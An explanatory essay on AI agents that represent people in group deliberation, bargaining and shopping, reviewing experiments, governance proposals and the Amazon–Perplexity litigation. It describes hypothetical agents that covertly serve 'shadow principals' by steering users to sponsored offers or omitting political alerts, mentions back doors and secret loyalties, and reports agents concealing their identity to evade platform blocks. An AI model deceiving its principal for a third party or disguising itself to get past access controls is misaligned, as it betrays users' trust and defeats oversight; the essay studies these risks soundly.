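A correction usually updates the agent's memory, so later opinions should improve, but earlier opinions on similar topics stay as they were unless the user finds and changes each one. Suppose Joan's agent has wrongly said in 15 discussions that she opposes all rent increases. If she corrects the same mistake in a sixteenth, she still has to find and fix the other 15. Low and colleagues point out that this problem grows with the agent's activity, so the users who rely most on their agents have the most to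 correct.

### Statements that nobody minds

Even if an agent reports its principal's opinion perfectly, the group's statement may contain little of it. Low and Duys compare their process to a popularity contest, which rewards bland statements because nobody objects to them. Low and colleagues tested this by using 10 methods to produce statements for 10 discussions. Two AI judges assessed how well each statement represented the participants, compared with one that a single model had written from all the opinions. The judges also scored how easily a policymaker could act on each statement, from 1 for a pure principle to 5 for a drafted policy.

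| How the statement was produced | Preferred as more representative (GPT judge / Claude judge) | Actionable, out of 5 (GPT judge / Claude judge) |
|---|---|---|
| One model, ordinary instructions | 50 / 50 per cent (by definition) | 1.8 / 1.4 |
| Habermolt's agents propose and rank | 62 / 93 per cent | 2.2 / 1.5 |
| One model, told to be specific | 26 / 87 per cent | 3.9 / 2.9 |

Habermolt's own method was the most representative, but its statements mostly named a kind of action without specifying who should take it. The single model told to be specific produced the most actionable statements but lost some support. Low and colleagues conclude that designers have to choose between representativeness and actionability or combine methods, for instance by having a model rewrite the winning statement more precisely.

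Being specific lowered the preference rate, but by how much is far from clear. The rate fell from 62 to 26 per cent with GPT as the judge, but only from 93 to 87 per cent with Claude, a drop that might well be acceptable in return for being specific. Neither judge was a user, and 10 discussions are too few to settle the matter.

Bland statements also make agents look more accurate than they are. Jarrett and colleagues call an agent faithful if the outcome is as good as it would have been if its principal had taken part. When the outcome is a statement that AI should be transparent and accountable, it would have been much the same whatever any agent said, so an agent can count as faithful even if it misrepresented its principal.

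Anthis and colleagues met this problem in 1,000 discussions in which agents representing simulated people drafted rules for swarms of AI agents. The agents quickly agreed. Afterwards, 90 per cent of the simulated people found the rule they most wanted in their own group's policy, but this was weak evidence of good representation because 69 per cent also found it in an unrelated group's policy. More than nine in ten policies, for example, required a human to approve certain actions. Anthis and colleagues therefore switched the task to dividing a budget, where more money for one priority means less for another.

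### Speaking, sending an agent or leaving it to one AI

They used such budgets in an experiment with 746 people, recruited online to match the American population in age, gender, ethnicity and politics. Participants divided money among four priorities on topics in AI policy. On deepfakes, for example, the choices were better detection, public education, penalties for people who post them, and a right to have them removed. Every participant went through three processes in random order:

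- In the direct discussion, she argued for herself in a group with four AI agents that played other members of the public.
- In the process with a representative, an agent asked her three questions and then spoke for her in a group of agents.
- In the third process, a single AI interviewed her and wrote the budget alone, using her answers and four mock interviews with simulated people.

In the first two processes, a neutral AI drafted the budget and revised it after each round. The representative had stricter instructions than Habermolt's agents. It could never say its principal held a view she hadn't expressed, and it couldn't accept a proposal for her. It could say what she would probably accept if it made clear that this was a guess. Joan's agent would need a similar rule when the committee turns to the pensioners.

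| Process | Satisfaction, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Direct discussion | 7.6 |
| Representative | 6.9 |
| Single AI | 6.1 |

People preferred having a representative to leaving the decision to a single AI, but liked speaking for themselves best. Anthis and colleagues report that representatives closed 68 per cent of the gap in satisfaction between a single AI deciding and people speaking for themselves. That figure matches only one of their three measures of satisfaction, a questionnaire after each process. Representatives closed a little over half of the gap on the direct comparison in the table, and about 40 per cent on ratings during the discussions. They closed 82 per cent of the gap in perceived fairness, and the remaining gap was small enough to be due to chance.

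These ratings are weaker evidence about the agents' accuracy than they might seem. Participants generally agreed that their agents had represented their opinions accurately and had said nothing they wouldn't have said, but Anthis and colleagues found that these judgements explained virtually none of the preference for speaking in person. Some participants' comments suggest other reasons. One felt that she had no agency in the discussion, and another felt that the agent had been "steamrolled". Participants whose agents argued more assertively were more favourable to being represented, so a provider that aimed only for satisfied users might make its agents pushier instead of more accurate.

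Participants' preferred budgets also changed between the start and end of the process, by an average of 15.4 percentage points when they took part themselves and 13.9 when an agent took part for them. The difference is small but statistically significant, and it is relevant to the value of taking part. These changes also make fidelity harder to measure, because an agent that matches its principal's budget exactly at the interview may be some way from what she wants by the end. Some of the change may be due to people answering a little differently the second time, since no group simply gave its preferences twice. If a person would repeat only 85 per cent of her own answers a week later, it would be unfair to expect her agent to match more than that.

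Even when participants joined a discussion directly, all the other members were AI agents, so the experiment doesn't compare sending an agent with meeting other people, which is the choice Joan faces. When Anthis and colleagues asked participants to imagine that comparison, the participants split evenly. Some had found it hard to keep up with the AI agents, so a slower human group might have suited them better. The experiment also never ran the same discussion once with a person and once with her agent to see whether the budget came out the same, which is the test that the definition of a representative requires.

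### Combining agents with a poll

Until somebody runs that test, a town could at least measure its agents' errors and correct for them. In the town where 55 per cent favour the rent cap but the agents report 49.5, the council could ask 1,000 randomly chosen residents for their own views, without showing them their agents' answers. Suppose 550 are in favour, but their agents had reported only 495. The agents understated support by 5.5 points in the sample, so the council adds 5.5 points to the figure for the whole town and gets 55 per cent.

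The poll alone would have given 55 per cent, with a margin of error of about 3 points either way. Combining it with the agents' answers reduces the margin to about 1.4 points, because the agents cover everybody and the sample only has to measure their mistakes. If the agents made random errors 20 per cent of the time, the margin would be about 2.8 points, hardly better than the poll's. So agents that make a few mistakes in one direction are dangerous if nobody checks them, but once somebody checks them they are more useful than agents that make many random errors.

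A council could use the corrected figure to decide whether a proposal deserves a proper vote. It could hardly treat the figure as the result of a vote, since it wouldn't know which residents' agents had misreported them. A committee of 11 is too small for this correction, so if Joan's agent is unsure what she thinks about the pensioners, it has to ask her.

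## Whose side the agent is on, and whether users can leave

When Joan's agent misreports her views by accident, she and its provider both want the mistake fixed. Their interests can diverge when the provider earns money by steering her choices. Her agent could then predict exactly what she wants and still give her something slightly different.

### Shadow principals

In *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, Stocker and Lehr (2025) discuss "shadow principals", parties whose aims an agent serves while its user believes it works only for her. Their examples are AI developers, platforms and advertisers. The state can also be a shadow principal, because it can dictate what a model may say. In *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025) note that Chinese models must follow the Communist Party's rules.

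A shadow principal can influence an agent through its training or through the information it finds when it searches. Stocker and Lehr expect advertisers to move some of their spending from websites to AI developers, because people whose agents shop for them don't have to look at advertisements.

LaMontagne's *How AI Agents for Commerce Could Shape Future Markets* describes a customer who is happy with the insurance policy an agent bought her but can't tell whether it was the best offer or a sponsored one. Suppose the cheapest policy that suits Joan costs £140 a year. Another insurer charges £155 for the same cover and pays her agent's provider £20 for each sale. The agent shows her only the £155 policy and two others, at £170 and £190. All three offers are real, and she picks the cheapest. She loses £15, which is too little to make her spend an evening checking. If a million users do the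 same, they lose £15 million and the provider earns £20 million.

A political bias can be even harder to notice. Suppose Joan asks her agent to tell her about any public consultation that affects her bills or her privacy. Over a year it alerts her to 12 relevant ones. It leaves out a thirteenth, on a proposed law that would force providers to let customers take their agent's memory to a competitor. Joan might learn about the cheaper insurance from a neighbour, but she won't notice that this alert is missing because she wasn't expecting it.

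An outsider with many test accounts could find biases that no single user can. A consumer group could ask an agent for home insurance 1,000 times and compare its recommendations with the cheapest suitable policies. Stocker and Lehr think good governance will depend on such measurement. Testing for missing political alerts would be slower, because the group would first have to decide which consultations each test user should hear about.

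Some providers disclose a conflicting interest. Meta launched a personal agent called Muse in September 2026, and according to Search Engine Journal's *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say* (2026), the company says that how people use Muse can influence the advertisements they see. Users who read this know that Meta has a commercial interest in how they use the agent, but they can't tell whether that interest affects any particular recommendation.

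### Krier's three layers

Krier expects an agent's loyalty to its user to have limits, and he compares its loyalties to a set of Russian dolls. The outermost is the law, so no agent may help its user commit fraud. Inside that are the provider's terms, which may, for example, rule out topics the company considers bad for its brand. Within these two limits, the agent should be a tireless advocate for its user, who should have complete control over what it knows about her.

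He relies mainly on competition to keep providers honest. With switching costs "approaching zero", he expects an agent that is too restrictive or serves somebody else to lose its users quickly. He points out that the number of developers is growing, that costs are falling, and that many businesses can now modify models themselves. He also thinks network effects are much weaker than on social media. This is a good point, since Joan can change her agent without persuading her friends to change theirs.

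For competition to work like this, users have to notice that an agent is disloyal and be able to leave without much trouble. They will easily notice an agent that is slow or expensive, or that won't discuss politics. The insurance commission is much harder to notice, so a provider could compete hard on speed and price while making money from biased recommendations. Krier accepts that markets may not be enough, and suggests public funding for agents, a "right to an agent" and public oversight of automated government.

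The rules that developers publish for their models add another party, the business that builds a product on the model. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec put OpenAI's own rules first, then the business's instructions, then the user's. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, also generally gives these businesses more trust than it gives users. It lets businesses restrict what Claude does for a user, but not turn Claude against the user's basic interests.

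Both documents resemble Krier's dolls, with the user in the middle. They are meant to protect Joan from an agent that works against her, but she needs more than that from a representative. An insurer could tell a model to discuss only the insurer's own policies. The model wouldn't be deceiving Joan, but it wouldn't find her the £140 policy either. The rules also describe how a developer wants its models to behave, and users can't easily check whether the models follow them.

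### Platform agents and agent advocates

Kapoor and colleagues want agents that put the user first. They distinguish a representative, such as a lawyer, who acts for one side, from a go-between, such as a matchmaker, who deals with both. Online platforms are go-betweens that also set the terms of their users' dealings and take a share of the value. A "platform agent" would extend this business. Today's platforms make statistical guesses about what will influence millions of people, and most people ignore most advertisements. A platform agent would have as much information about its user as a close friend does, and could use it to sell her things.

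An "agent advocate" would act only in its user's interests. It would run on her device or in an encrypted private cloud, where she could see what it did with her data. It could read a social media site for her and bring back her friends' news without advertising or tracking. If buyers and sellers each had one, they would depend less on the platform that connects them.

Kapoor and colleagues expect platform agents to win by default. The big platforms already have the users and the data, can buy or obstruct small competitors, and need to earn back the billions they have invested in AI. LaMontagne reports that Shahidi and colleagues draw a similar distinction, between a "bowling-shoe" agent supplied by the platform, named after the shoes bowling alleys rent out, and a "bring-your-own" agent that works across many sites. Shahidi told LaMontagne that either kind could prevail, depending on what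 firms build and which kinds of access regulators protect.

Agent advocates face serious objections, several of which Kapoor and colleagues raise themselves. Many people may prefer a platform's agent because it is more convenient, just as hundreds of millions use the platforms' chatbots although others exist. A company that sells loyal agents has the same reasons as any other to start taking commissions later. Earlier attempts to decentralise the internet mostly failed, and nobody yet knows how to guarantee that an agent is loyal to anyone. Kapoor and colleagues reply that platform agents and agent advocates are two ends of a spectrum, and that it is worth moving as far towards advocates as safety permits. If that is right, it matters a lot whether Joan can leave an agent that moves towards the platform end.

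### What it costs to leave

Lock-in means that leaving a provider is so difficult that users stay even when it serves them badly. With a representative, this is partly because of its memory. After two years, Joan's agent has learned how she feels about the boiler, the pensioners and many other matters, and some of this is reflected in how it makes decisions but isn't written down. She has also given it permissions, such as access to her bank account and a spending limit she settled on after a few mistakes. It is also connected to her email, her calendar and the other tenants' agents. Kapoor and colleagues warn that platforms may design their services to work best with their own agents, which would make these connections harder to replace.

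Suppose a competitor's agent would be worth £5 a month more to Joan, but she would have to spend £100 worth of time setting it up and teaching it what her present agent knows. She would need 100 ÷ 5 = 20 months to recover the £100. If she expects to change agents again in a year, she would gain £60 and lose £100 by switching, so she stays. Her provider can let its service fall £5 a month behind the competition and still keep her.

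| Joan's situation | Cost of switching | Expected gain per month | Months to pay off |
|---|---|---|---|
| She knows the new agent is better | £100 | £5 | 20 |
| There is an even chance that it is no better | £100 | £2.50 | 40 |
| She waits two years, and has more to teach it | £160 | £5 | 32 |
| She can bring her old agent's memory with her | £40 | £5 | 8 |

The second row connects lock-in to shadow principals. Joan can't easily tell how loyal her own agent is, and she knows even less about one she has never used. This doubt alone doubles the time before switching leaves her better off.

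Providers still compete when people are locked in, but more of the competition takes place before people choose. Providers may offer new users a free year and recover the money later. A competitor could pay Joan £100 to switch if it expected to earn more than that from her once she had settled in. She would be better off for a while, but then locked in again.

Krier's near-zero switching costs are plausible for some agents. An agent that only looks for cheap insurance needs little more than Joan's address and a list of her belongings. Agents could also make switching easier, for instance by having the new one interview the old one. But a political representative is useful mainly because it knows its principal well, so it is probably among the hardest to replace. Stocker and Lehr see a paradox here, because the better an agent serves someone, the more she trusts it and the more harm it can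 do if it stops being loyal.

### Letting outsiders train the models

In *The best approaches for mitigating “the intelligence curse” (or gradual disempowerment)*, Greenblatt's first proposal to counter the loss of human influence is to require AI companies to let outsiders train their models. He calls this mandatory interoperability for alignment and fine-tuning. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, which changes it more deeply than written instructions can. Many firms could then train the same powerful model to be loyal to individual users and compete to do this best.

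A company could technically comply while offering access too limited to be useful. Greenblatt therefore wants outsiders to be able to adjust the whole model and attach tools that read its internal workings. Independent inspectors would check that the access was genuine. Alternatively, companies would hand their models to several secure third parties, which would provide the access. He compares the idea to rules that separate a telephone network from the services sold over it, and to Chromium, the shared software behind many web browsers. AI companies could earn roughly as much as before by selling access to their models, so they would have less reason to resist than if they had to give the models away.

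The proposal needs an exception for dangerous uses, since someone could train a model to help make biological weapons. Whoever enforces the exception could stretch it to exclude competitors or political opponents. Greenblatt would limit the exception to a fixed standard for preventing misuse, and would stop companies from using their terms of service to control what trainers do. At a minimum, he wants the terms and the process for banning users to be transparent.

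One commenter doubts that fine-tuning would help much, because nearly all of most people's personal data would fit into an ordinary model's instructions. That may be true of training a separate model for each person. But in the British experiment by Jarrett and colleagues, models trained on many people's discussions represented new people better than models without that training, so a specialised firm might still improve on a general product. The same commenter objects that AI companies would keep their profits and their more advanced internal models. Another replies that firms selling fine-tuned versions could take some of those profits.

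Fine-tuning may also fail to remove a bias that the original developer put in the model. Greenblatt wants representatives without back doors or secret loyalties, but a trainer that doesn't know what to look for may miss them. The trainer also has interests of its own. If it takes the insurer's £20, Joan still ends up with the £155 policy, although she has other trainers to choose from.

### Moving the memory

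A simpler remedy is to let Joan take her agent's memory with her. Kapoor and colleagues suggest that governments explore applying existing data portability rules to agents before people are locked in. In the example, portability cuts the cost of switching from £100 to £40 and the wait from 20 months to 8.

Switching providers works best when the agent's memory is an ordinary document that people can read, as it is on Habermolt. Joan could copy the text to another provider in a minute. But a provider may also store what it has learned in forms that only its own software can use, or by training the model itself. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation lets people move personal data they have provided to a company, but that right doesn't clearly extend to conclusions the company has drawn from it. If Joan told her agent that she hates cold mornings and it concluded that she would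 pay more for a new boiler, she might get back only what she told it.

A portable memory can also spread mistakes and secrets. If the old agent wrongly recorded that Joan opposes all rent increases, the error will carry over to the new one unless she catches it in the file. The file may also contain things her neighbours told her agent in confidence, and anyone who tricks her into exporting it learns everything in it, including her £60 maximum. The new agent still needs its own permissions and connections, which make up the remaining £40.

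### Models that a provider can't withdraw

Agents can also run on open-weight models, which anyone can download and use. A small company could build a loyal agent on a closed model from OpenAI or Anthropic, but Kapoor and colleagues consider this too fragile because the developer could change its strategy and cut the company off. With an open-weight model, Joan's agent would keep working even if the model's developer lost interest or became a competitor.

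But somebody has to pay to train these models. In 2025, many of the leading open models came from platform companies such as Meta, Google and Alibaba. Writing that year, Kapoor and colleagues expected American platforms to use their licences to forbid agents that took revenue away from them. Users could often get around the censorship in Chinese models, but might not always be able to. Kapoor and colleagues therefore want democratic governments to fund public models and the computing power to run them, since the best agents may need more than a home computer can provide.

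A public model would have no advertisers, but its users would depend on the government, as they would with the state-run agents that a reader of Kulveit's post proposed. It would therefore need independent management and would ideally be one of several options. (Governments that depend on foreign models have a similar problem with other people's governments.)

Greenblatt is sceptical of open models for different reasons. He thinks they would struggle to compete with the big AI companies' best systems. He also thinks forcing companies to release very capable models would be dangerous, because nobody could take them back if people used them to make weapons. His interoperability proposal is meant to create some of the same competition without that risk. Open models may still be good enough to tell a committee about Joan's boiler, though she might want a stronger one if the landlord's agent uses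 one.

### A duty of loyalty

A lawyer may not secretly take money from the other side. Legislators could put agents' providers under a similar duty and let users or a regulator sue providers that break it. Kapoor and colleagues suggest a digital credential that could support this duty by certifying that an agent has a fiduciary responsibility, meaning it must put its principal's interests first. Joan's agent could then refuse to share her details with agents without the credential.

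The duty is easier to enforce against payments than against biased judgement. An auditor who finds the £20 commissions in the provider's accounts has good evidence without examining the model. The missing alert about the thirteenth consultation leaves no such record. The provider may never have told the agent to hide the consultation, and the agent may have learned to do so from training data or made a mistake. A court would have to decide whether the provider is disloyal if it benefits from a bias it didn't intend and didn't look for.

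Existing laws cover parts of the problem. Kapoor and colleagues cite Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, which prohibits some forms of manipulation, and the Digital Services Act, which they see as a model for transparency requirements and outside audits of large platforms. In 2025 they thought a comparable American AI law was highly unlikely, and noted that the United States had no general federal consumer privacy law, although some states, including California, had their own. They also mention the stricter option of banning large platforms from controlling the agents people use for sensitive services such as banking and healthcare. Such a ban would remove a conflict of interest without a court having to find it, but it would also take away products that many customers might like.

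### Amazon and its customers' agents

A loyal agent is of little use if platforms block it. Kapoor and colleagues propose that competition regulators stop platforms from blocking agents that use their websites as a person would, and perhaps require platforms to provide a direct connection for authorised agents. They compare this to net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic alike.

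Amazon's dispute with the AI company Perplexity has become an important test of what American law already allows. Perplexity's browser, Comet, includes an assistant that can log in to a customer's Amazon account and shop for her. In its *Demand to Cease and Desist* (2025), sent in October 2025, Amazon told Perplexity to stop disguising Comet as Google Chrome and to identify its agents. In a blog post quoted by Digital Commerce 360 (2025), Perplexity replied that easier shopping should please Amazon, but that Amazon cared more about showing people advertisements and sponsored results. Both companies have money at stake. According to The Paypers' *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI agent over shopping access* (2026), Amazon earned more than $68 billion from advertising in 2025, and it has shopping agents of its own.

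Amazon sued over Comet's agent in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. In March 2026 a judge temporarily barred the agent from Amazon's site. Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) explained that, under the decision, an agent might break the law by using a website that had barred it, even with its user's permission.

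The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, overturned the ban on 4 August. In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, Judge Smith (2026) based the decision on how the assistant works. It takes screenshots of the page in the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for the next step. Perplexity's servers never communicate directly with Amazon's. The court concluded that the user, rather than Perplexity, "accesses" Amazon, with the assistant as her tool, so Perplexity probably hadn't broken the hacking law. It also worried that Amazon's interpretation of the law could make ordinary shoppers criminally liable for helping Perplexity.

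The ruling is narrow. Smith wrote that it creates no new legal regime for AI agents, and left open whether Perplexity might be responsible if it exercised more control over the assistant. According to a footnote, Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. The Knight First Amendment Institute had urged the court to reject Amazon's reading of the hacking law, and the court did, but the ruling did not give customers a right to send an agent.

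After the court refused to reconsider its decision on 10 September, Amazon turned to its terms of use and began blocking Muse on 20 September. Amazon also asked Meta to remove Amazon's shop from Muse, as Bishop (2026) first reported in *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*. Shoppers saw a message that an unauthorised agent violated the conditions they had accepted. Those conditions bind the shopper and not Meta, as Search Engine Journal points out, so a shopper who sends an agent is the one who breaches them.

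*Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the next day Amazon filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. On 1 December 2026, a judge dismissed parts of the new suit but let Amazon's claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads go ahead (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*). The August ruling depended on how the software worked, so it may not protect a version that works differently.

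Amazon has a reasonable case for some control. It says that Muse appears to store customers' passwords and uses their accounts without identifying itself. Meta says that Muse can use stored passwords without seeing them. Amazon also argues that food delivery apps normally get a restaurant's agreement before taking orders for it. Amazon's own Buy for Me agent identifies itself and lets brands opt out. But the appeals court found that Amazon had limited evidence of security risks from Comet. Shopify, another large e-commerce company, lets Muse complete purchases, so cooperation seems possible despite the risks.

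The hardest question is whether an agent should have to identify itself. Perplexity chose not to send Amazon a label identifying its agent, which Amazon could have used to block it. Search Engine Journal found that 100 of the 101 entries in Amazon's published instructions for automated visitors barred the software they covered from the entire site. Muse had no label that Amazon could add to the list. Under these conditions, an agent that would be shut out for identifying itself can get in by concealing what it is, until somebody detects it. Kapoor and colleagues would require agents to carry credentials and forbid platforms from blocking them. The two rules depend on each other, because an agent has little reason to identify itself if the platform can then turn it away.

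Even if agents had a right to enter a platform, the platform could show them worse prices or charge them a fee. The right would also help Meta as much as a small company with a loyal agent, because it would apply to agents regardless of whom they serve.

The same conflict could arise in politics. If a council ran its rent cap consultation on a website that accepted only the council's own agent, the body Joan was trying to influence would be choosing her representative. Habermolt avoids this by accepting outside agents on equal terms. A council would have to check identity more strictly than Habermolt does, to make sure that each agent represents one real resident, but it could ask for that proof without deciding which company's agent residents may use.

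## Whether stronger agents win more

Even if Joan's agent is loyal and nobody blocks it, the landlord's may be stronger. His agent could use a more capable model, or the same model with more computing power, which lets it think longer before each offer. He may also be in a better position because he can wait longer, knows more than she does, or has other people interested in the flat. The remedy depends on which of these gets him a higher rent, because a better model wouldn't stop Joan's lease from running out.

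### Bargaining between equally able agents

A 1982 model by the economist Ariel Rubinstein shows how much bargaining position alone can affect the outcome. Two people take turns making offers on how to divide a sum of money. Whoever refuses an offer makes the next one, but the delay makes the money worth less to both. A person's discount factor is the fraction of its value that the money keeps for them after one round of delay, so more patient people have higher factors. With a factor of 0.9, a pound agreed one round later is worth 90p now.

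Suppose the landlord has agreed to replace the boiler, so Joan would pay up to £60 a month more. He would rather keep the old rent than lose her, which leaves £60 to divide. His discount factor is 0.9, and hers is 0.8 because her lease ends soon. Both know all this, and neither makes mistakes. If the landlord makes the first offer, he has to give Joan as much as she could get by refusing and making her own offer a round later. Her offer would have to match what he could get by refusing in turn. If x is his share when he makes the offer and y is her share when she does, then

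x = 1 − 0.8y and y = 1 − 0.9x

which gives x ≈ 0.71. *Information Bargaining* (2025) states the general solution for the person who goes first, whose factor is δ₁, against someone whose factor is δ₂:

x = (1 − δ₂) / (1 − δ₁δ₂)

The landlord gets about 71 per cent of the £60, so Joan's rent goes up by £43. If she makes the first offer instead, he still gets 64 per cent. If both had a factor of 0.9, whoever went first would get only 53 per cent.

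Faster agents would not remove this advantage. If they could exchange a hundred offers in the time that one takes now, who went first would hardly matter, but the landlord would still get about 68 per cent. Another flat would help Joan only if moving there were worth more to her than the £17 she already keeps by staying. If moving would leave her as well off as saving £30 of the £60, for example, the landlord would have to let her keep £30.

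Real agents know less than the two in this model, and they make mistakes. Experiments can show how much a better model helps them.

### A market where agents traded for colleagues

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market the company set up for 69 employees in San Francisco. Claude interviewed each of them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell. Their agents, with $100 each, then haggled over real belongings without consulting the employees again.

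The company ran the market four times in parallel. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then its leading model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. People with Opus completed about two more deals than people with Haiku. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. The median price was only $12. A broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did.

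People with the weaker model gave little sign of noticing. On a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants rated Opus deals 4.05 on average and Haiku deals 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results, a difference that could easily be chance. They could see all the results, whereas a customer in an ordinary market sees only her own. But a sample of 28 is too small to show that nobody notices, because a test of this size would usually miss a real preference for the better results if only 60 per cent of people held it.

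The lower prices that Opus got as a buyer meant less money for sellers, so this advantage would disappear if everyone had Opus. The extra deals might remain, since a deal can leave both sides better off.

Telling an agent to be aggressive made no clear difference. Sellers who gave this instruction got about $6 more per item, but almost entirely because they had named higher asking prices in their interviews. This finding is weaker than the comparison of models, because participants chose their own instructions. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) describes another experimental marketplace, where results varied more among agents following people's prompts than among people negotiating for themselves. Instructions may therefore matter more in other settings.

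### Selling with a weak model

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models bargain over houses, vehicles and electronic devices with real retail prices. Both agents knew the retail price. The buyer's agent also knew its own budget, and the seller's also knew an estimate of the wholesale cost. When weaker models bought from DeepSeek-R1, one of the best negotiators, they paid 1 to 2 per cent more than DeepSeek-R1 paid when it bought from a copy of itself. When weaker models sold to it, they got 7 to 14 per cent less.

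These percentages are of the sale price, so the effect on a seller's profit is larger. If the item cost the seller 70 per cent of the usual price, a 14 per cent discount takes almost half the profit. Joan is a buyer here, and buyers' losses were smaller, but 2 per cent of her £1,200 monthly rent would still be £24.

Weak models also revealed their users' budgets. Some buying agents paid more than the retail price, often after telling the seller their budget when asked, although they had been instructed to reveal it only if necessary. One small model, Qwen2.5-7B, exceeded its budget in about 12 per cent of cases, compared with 3 per cent or less for six of the other models. Joan's £60 maximum is safe only if her agent is good enough to keep it secret. All nine models are old, so their exact losses are a poor guide to today's agents, but newer models have not closed the gap between strong and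 weak negotiators.

### Patience against capability

In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations between newer models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. In each, a buyer with private information about demand bargained with a supplier over quantity and payment. As in Rubinstein's model, both agents knew each side's discount factor.

More capable models mainly made deals more valuable and safer. When each model negotiated with a copy of itself, the top models achieved 98.9 per cent of the possible gains and the weakest group 91.0 per cent. The weakest group also agreed to contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2 per cent of negotiations. The middle group did so in 0.6 per cent, and the top models never did.

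How the two sides divided the gains depended more on patience than on capability. Liang and Xu could explain only 15 per cent of the variation in the buyer's share. Patience accounts for 90 per cent of that explained variation, and capability for 8 per cent. Both sides in these negotiations also used the same model, so neither had a better one. Liang and Xu's tests with GPT-5.2 and the weaker GPT-5-mini are more relevant to Joan.

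| | Buyer uses GPT-5.2 | Buyer uses GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Seller uses GPT-5.2 | Buyer gets 38 per cent | Buyer gets 35 per cent |
| Seller uses GPT-5-mini | Buyer gets 52 per cent | Buyer gets 42 per cent |

Buyers gained only 3 points by upgrading their model when they faced the stronger seller, but 10 points when they faced the weaker one. As in the experiment by Zhu and colleagues, the seller's model mattered more than the buyer's. If renting a flat works the same way, buying an excellent agent wouldn't help Joan much against a landlord who also has one.

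Changing which side was in a hurry moved the buyer's share much further, from about 26 to 67 per cent. But the hurried side had a discount factor of 0.4, so it lost more than half of its potential gain with each round of delay, and few tenants are under that much pressure. The more patient side also gained less from its advantage than theory predicts. In the main experiment, an impatient buyer facing a patient seller got 40 per cent, when the predicted share was about 13.

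A model that does well on general tests can still be a poor negotiator. When the three companies' top models negotiated with each other, Google's Gemini 3 Pro kept 48 per cent as a seller, while Alibaba's Qwen3-Max kept only 27 per cent.

Liang and Xu point out that a principal can partly set her agent's patience by telling it to act as though delay does her little harm. Joan could try this, but in the experiment the researchers told both agents the discount factors, so neither had to take the other's word for them. The landlord's agent would have good reason to doubt Joan's claim, because she could make it whether or not it was true. If the bluff failed, her lease would still be running out.

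### What extra computing buys

In the contest Kulveit imagines between Joan's cheap model and a company's expensive one, the company has both a better model and more computing power. There is much less evidence about the effect of computing power than about that of a better model. When Liang and Xu varied how much GPT-5.2 reasoned before it answered, more reasoning led to quicker agreement but didn't detectably change the division. But both sides apparently had the same setting, so the test doesn't show what happens when only the landlord pays for more reasoning.

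More reasoning isn't always better, either. According to *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026), extra computation helps with hard problems, but one comparison of agents found lower accuracy at higher effort in most of its runs.

Computing power may be more valuable when it is used to run many agents. *Agentic Inequality* (2025) treats the number of agents someone can run as a separate advantage from the agents' quality. A landlord with 5,000 flats can use agents to negotiate every lease and learn from the results which opening offers work best, whereas Joan negotiates only one lease a year. Experiments that examine one negotiation at a time can't measure this advantage.

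### Influence in a group discussion

When Joan's agent speaks in a meeting, it is trying to move the group's decision towards what she wants, not dividing £60 with a single opponent. Anthis and colleagues studied this in 5,947 discussions, separately from their experiment with real participants. Each group again had to divide a budget among four priorities, with a neutral AI writing the draft, but all five members were agents for simulated people.

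They measured how close the final budget was to the one that each simulated person had wanted beforehand:

similarity = 100 − ½ Σ |pᵢ − gᵢ|

Here pᵢ is the percentage she wanted for a priority and gᵢ is the percentage the group gave it. If she wanted 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent and the group gave each priority 25 per cent, the differences add up to 40, and the similarity is 80.

A high score doesn't prove influence, because someone with average views would get one without saying anything. The researchers therefore randomly gave agents different instructions and compared the scores. Agents had more influence when they wrote longer messages, were less cooperative, stated their principals' preferences in numbers or spoke later in the round. Telling them to be more analytical made no significant difference. Of the five models, Claude Opus 5 had the most influence and Mistral Large the least, while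 GPT-5.6 Sol, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 were about equal.

A second experiment, with 6,000 discussions between agents that all used Google's Gemini models, gives a sense of scale. The simulated people's preferences scored 75.0 against their own group's budget and 68.8 against other groups' budgets on the same topic, so having an agent in the discussion raised the score by about 6 points.

| Change | Gain in similarity |
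|---|---|
| Writing about 100 words per message instead of 5 | 3.4 points |
| Being as uncooperative as possible instead of as cooperative as possible | 3.1 points |
| Stating preferences in numbers | 2.5 points |
| Speaking fifth instead of first | 1.8 points |
| Using the most influential Gemini model instead of the least | 1.3 points |

The first two figures apply the average effect to the whole range of instructions. Within one family of models, knowing what to tell an agent helped more than having the best version. Project Deal's results suggested the opposite, but sellers there could refuse a pushy buyer's offer, whereas nobody in these discussions had a veto. The neutral writer had to work with whatever the agents sent it. A human chair might have less patience with a rude agent, but we can't tell from this experiment because everyone involved was simulated.

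### If everyone learns the same tricks

Anthis and colleagues warn that people who discover these effects could use them to gain undue influence. In their other experiment, 80 per cent of participants shared this worry. Frequent users and organised lobbies would benefit first. A provider could also give all its customers the advantage by making its agents long-winded by default.

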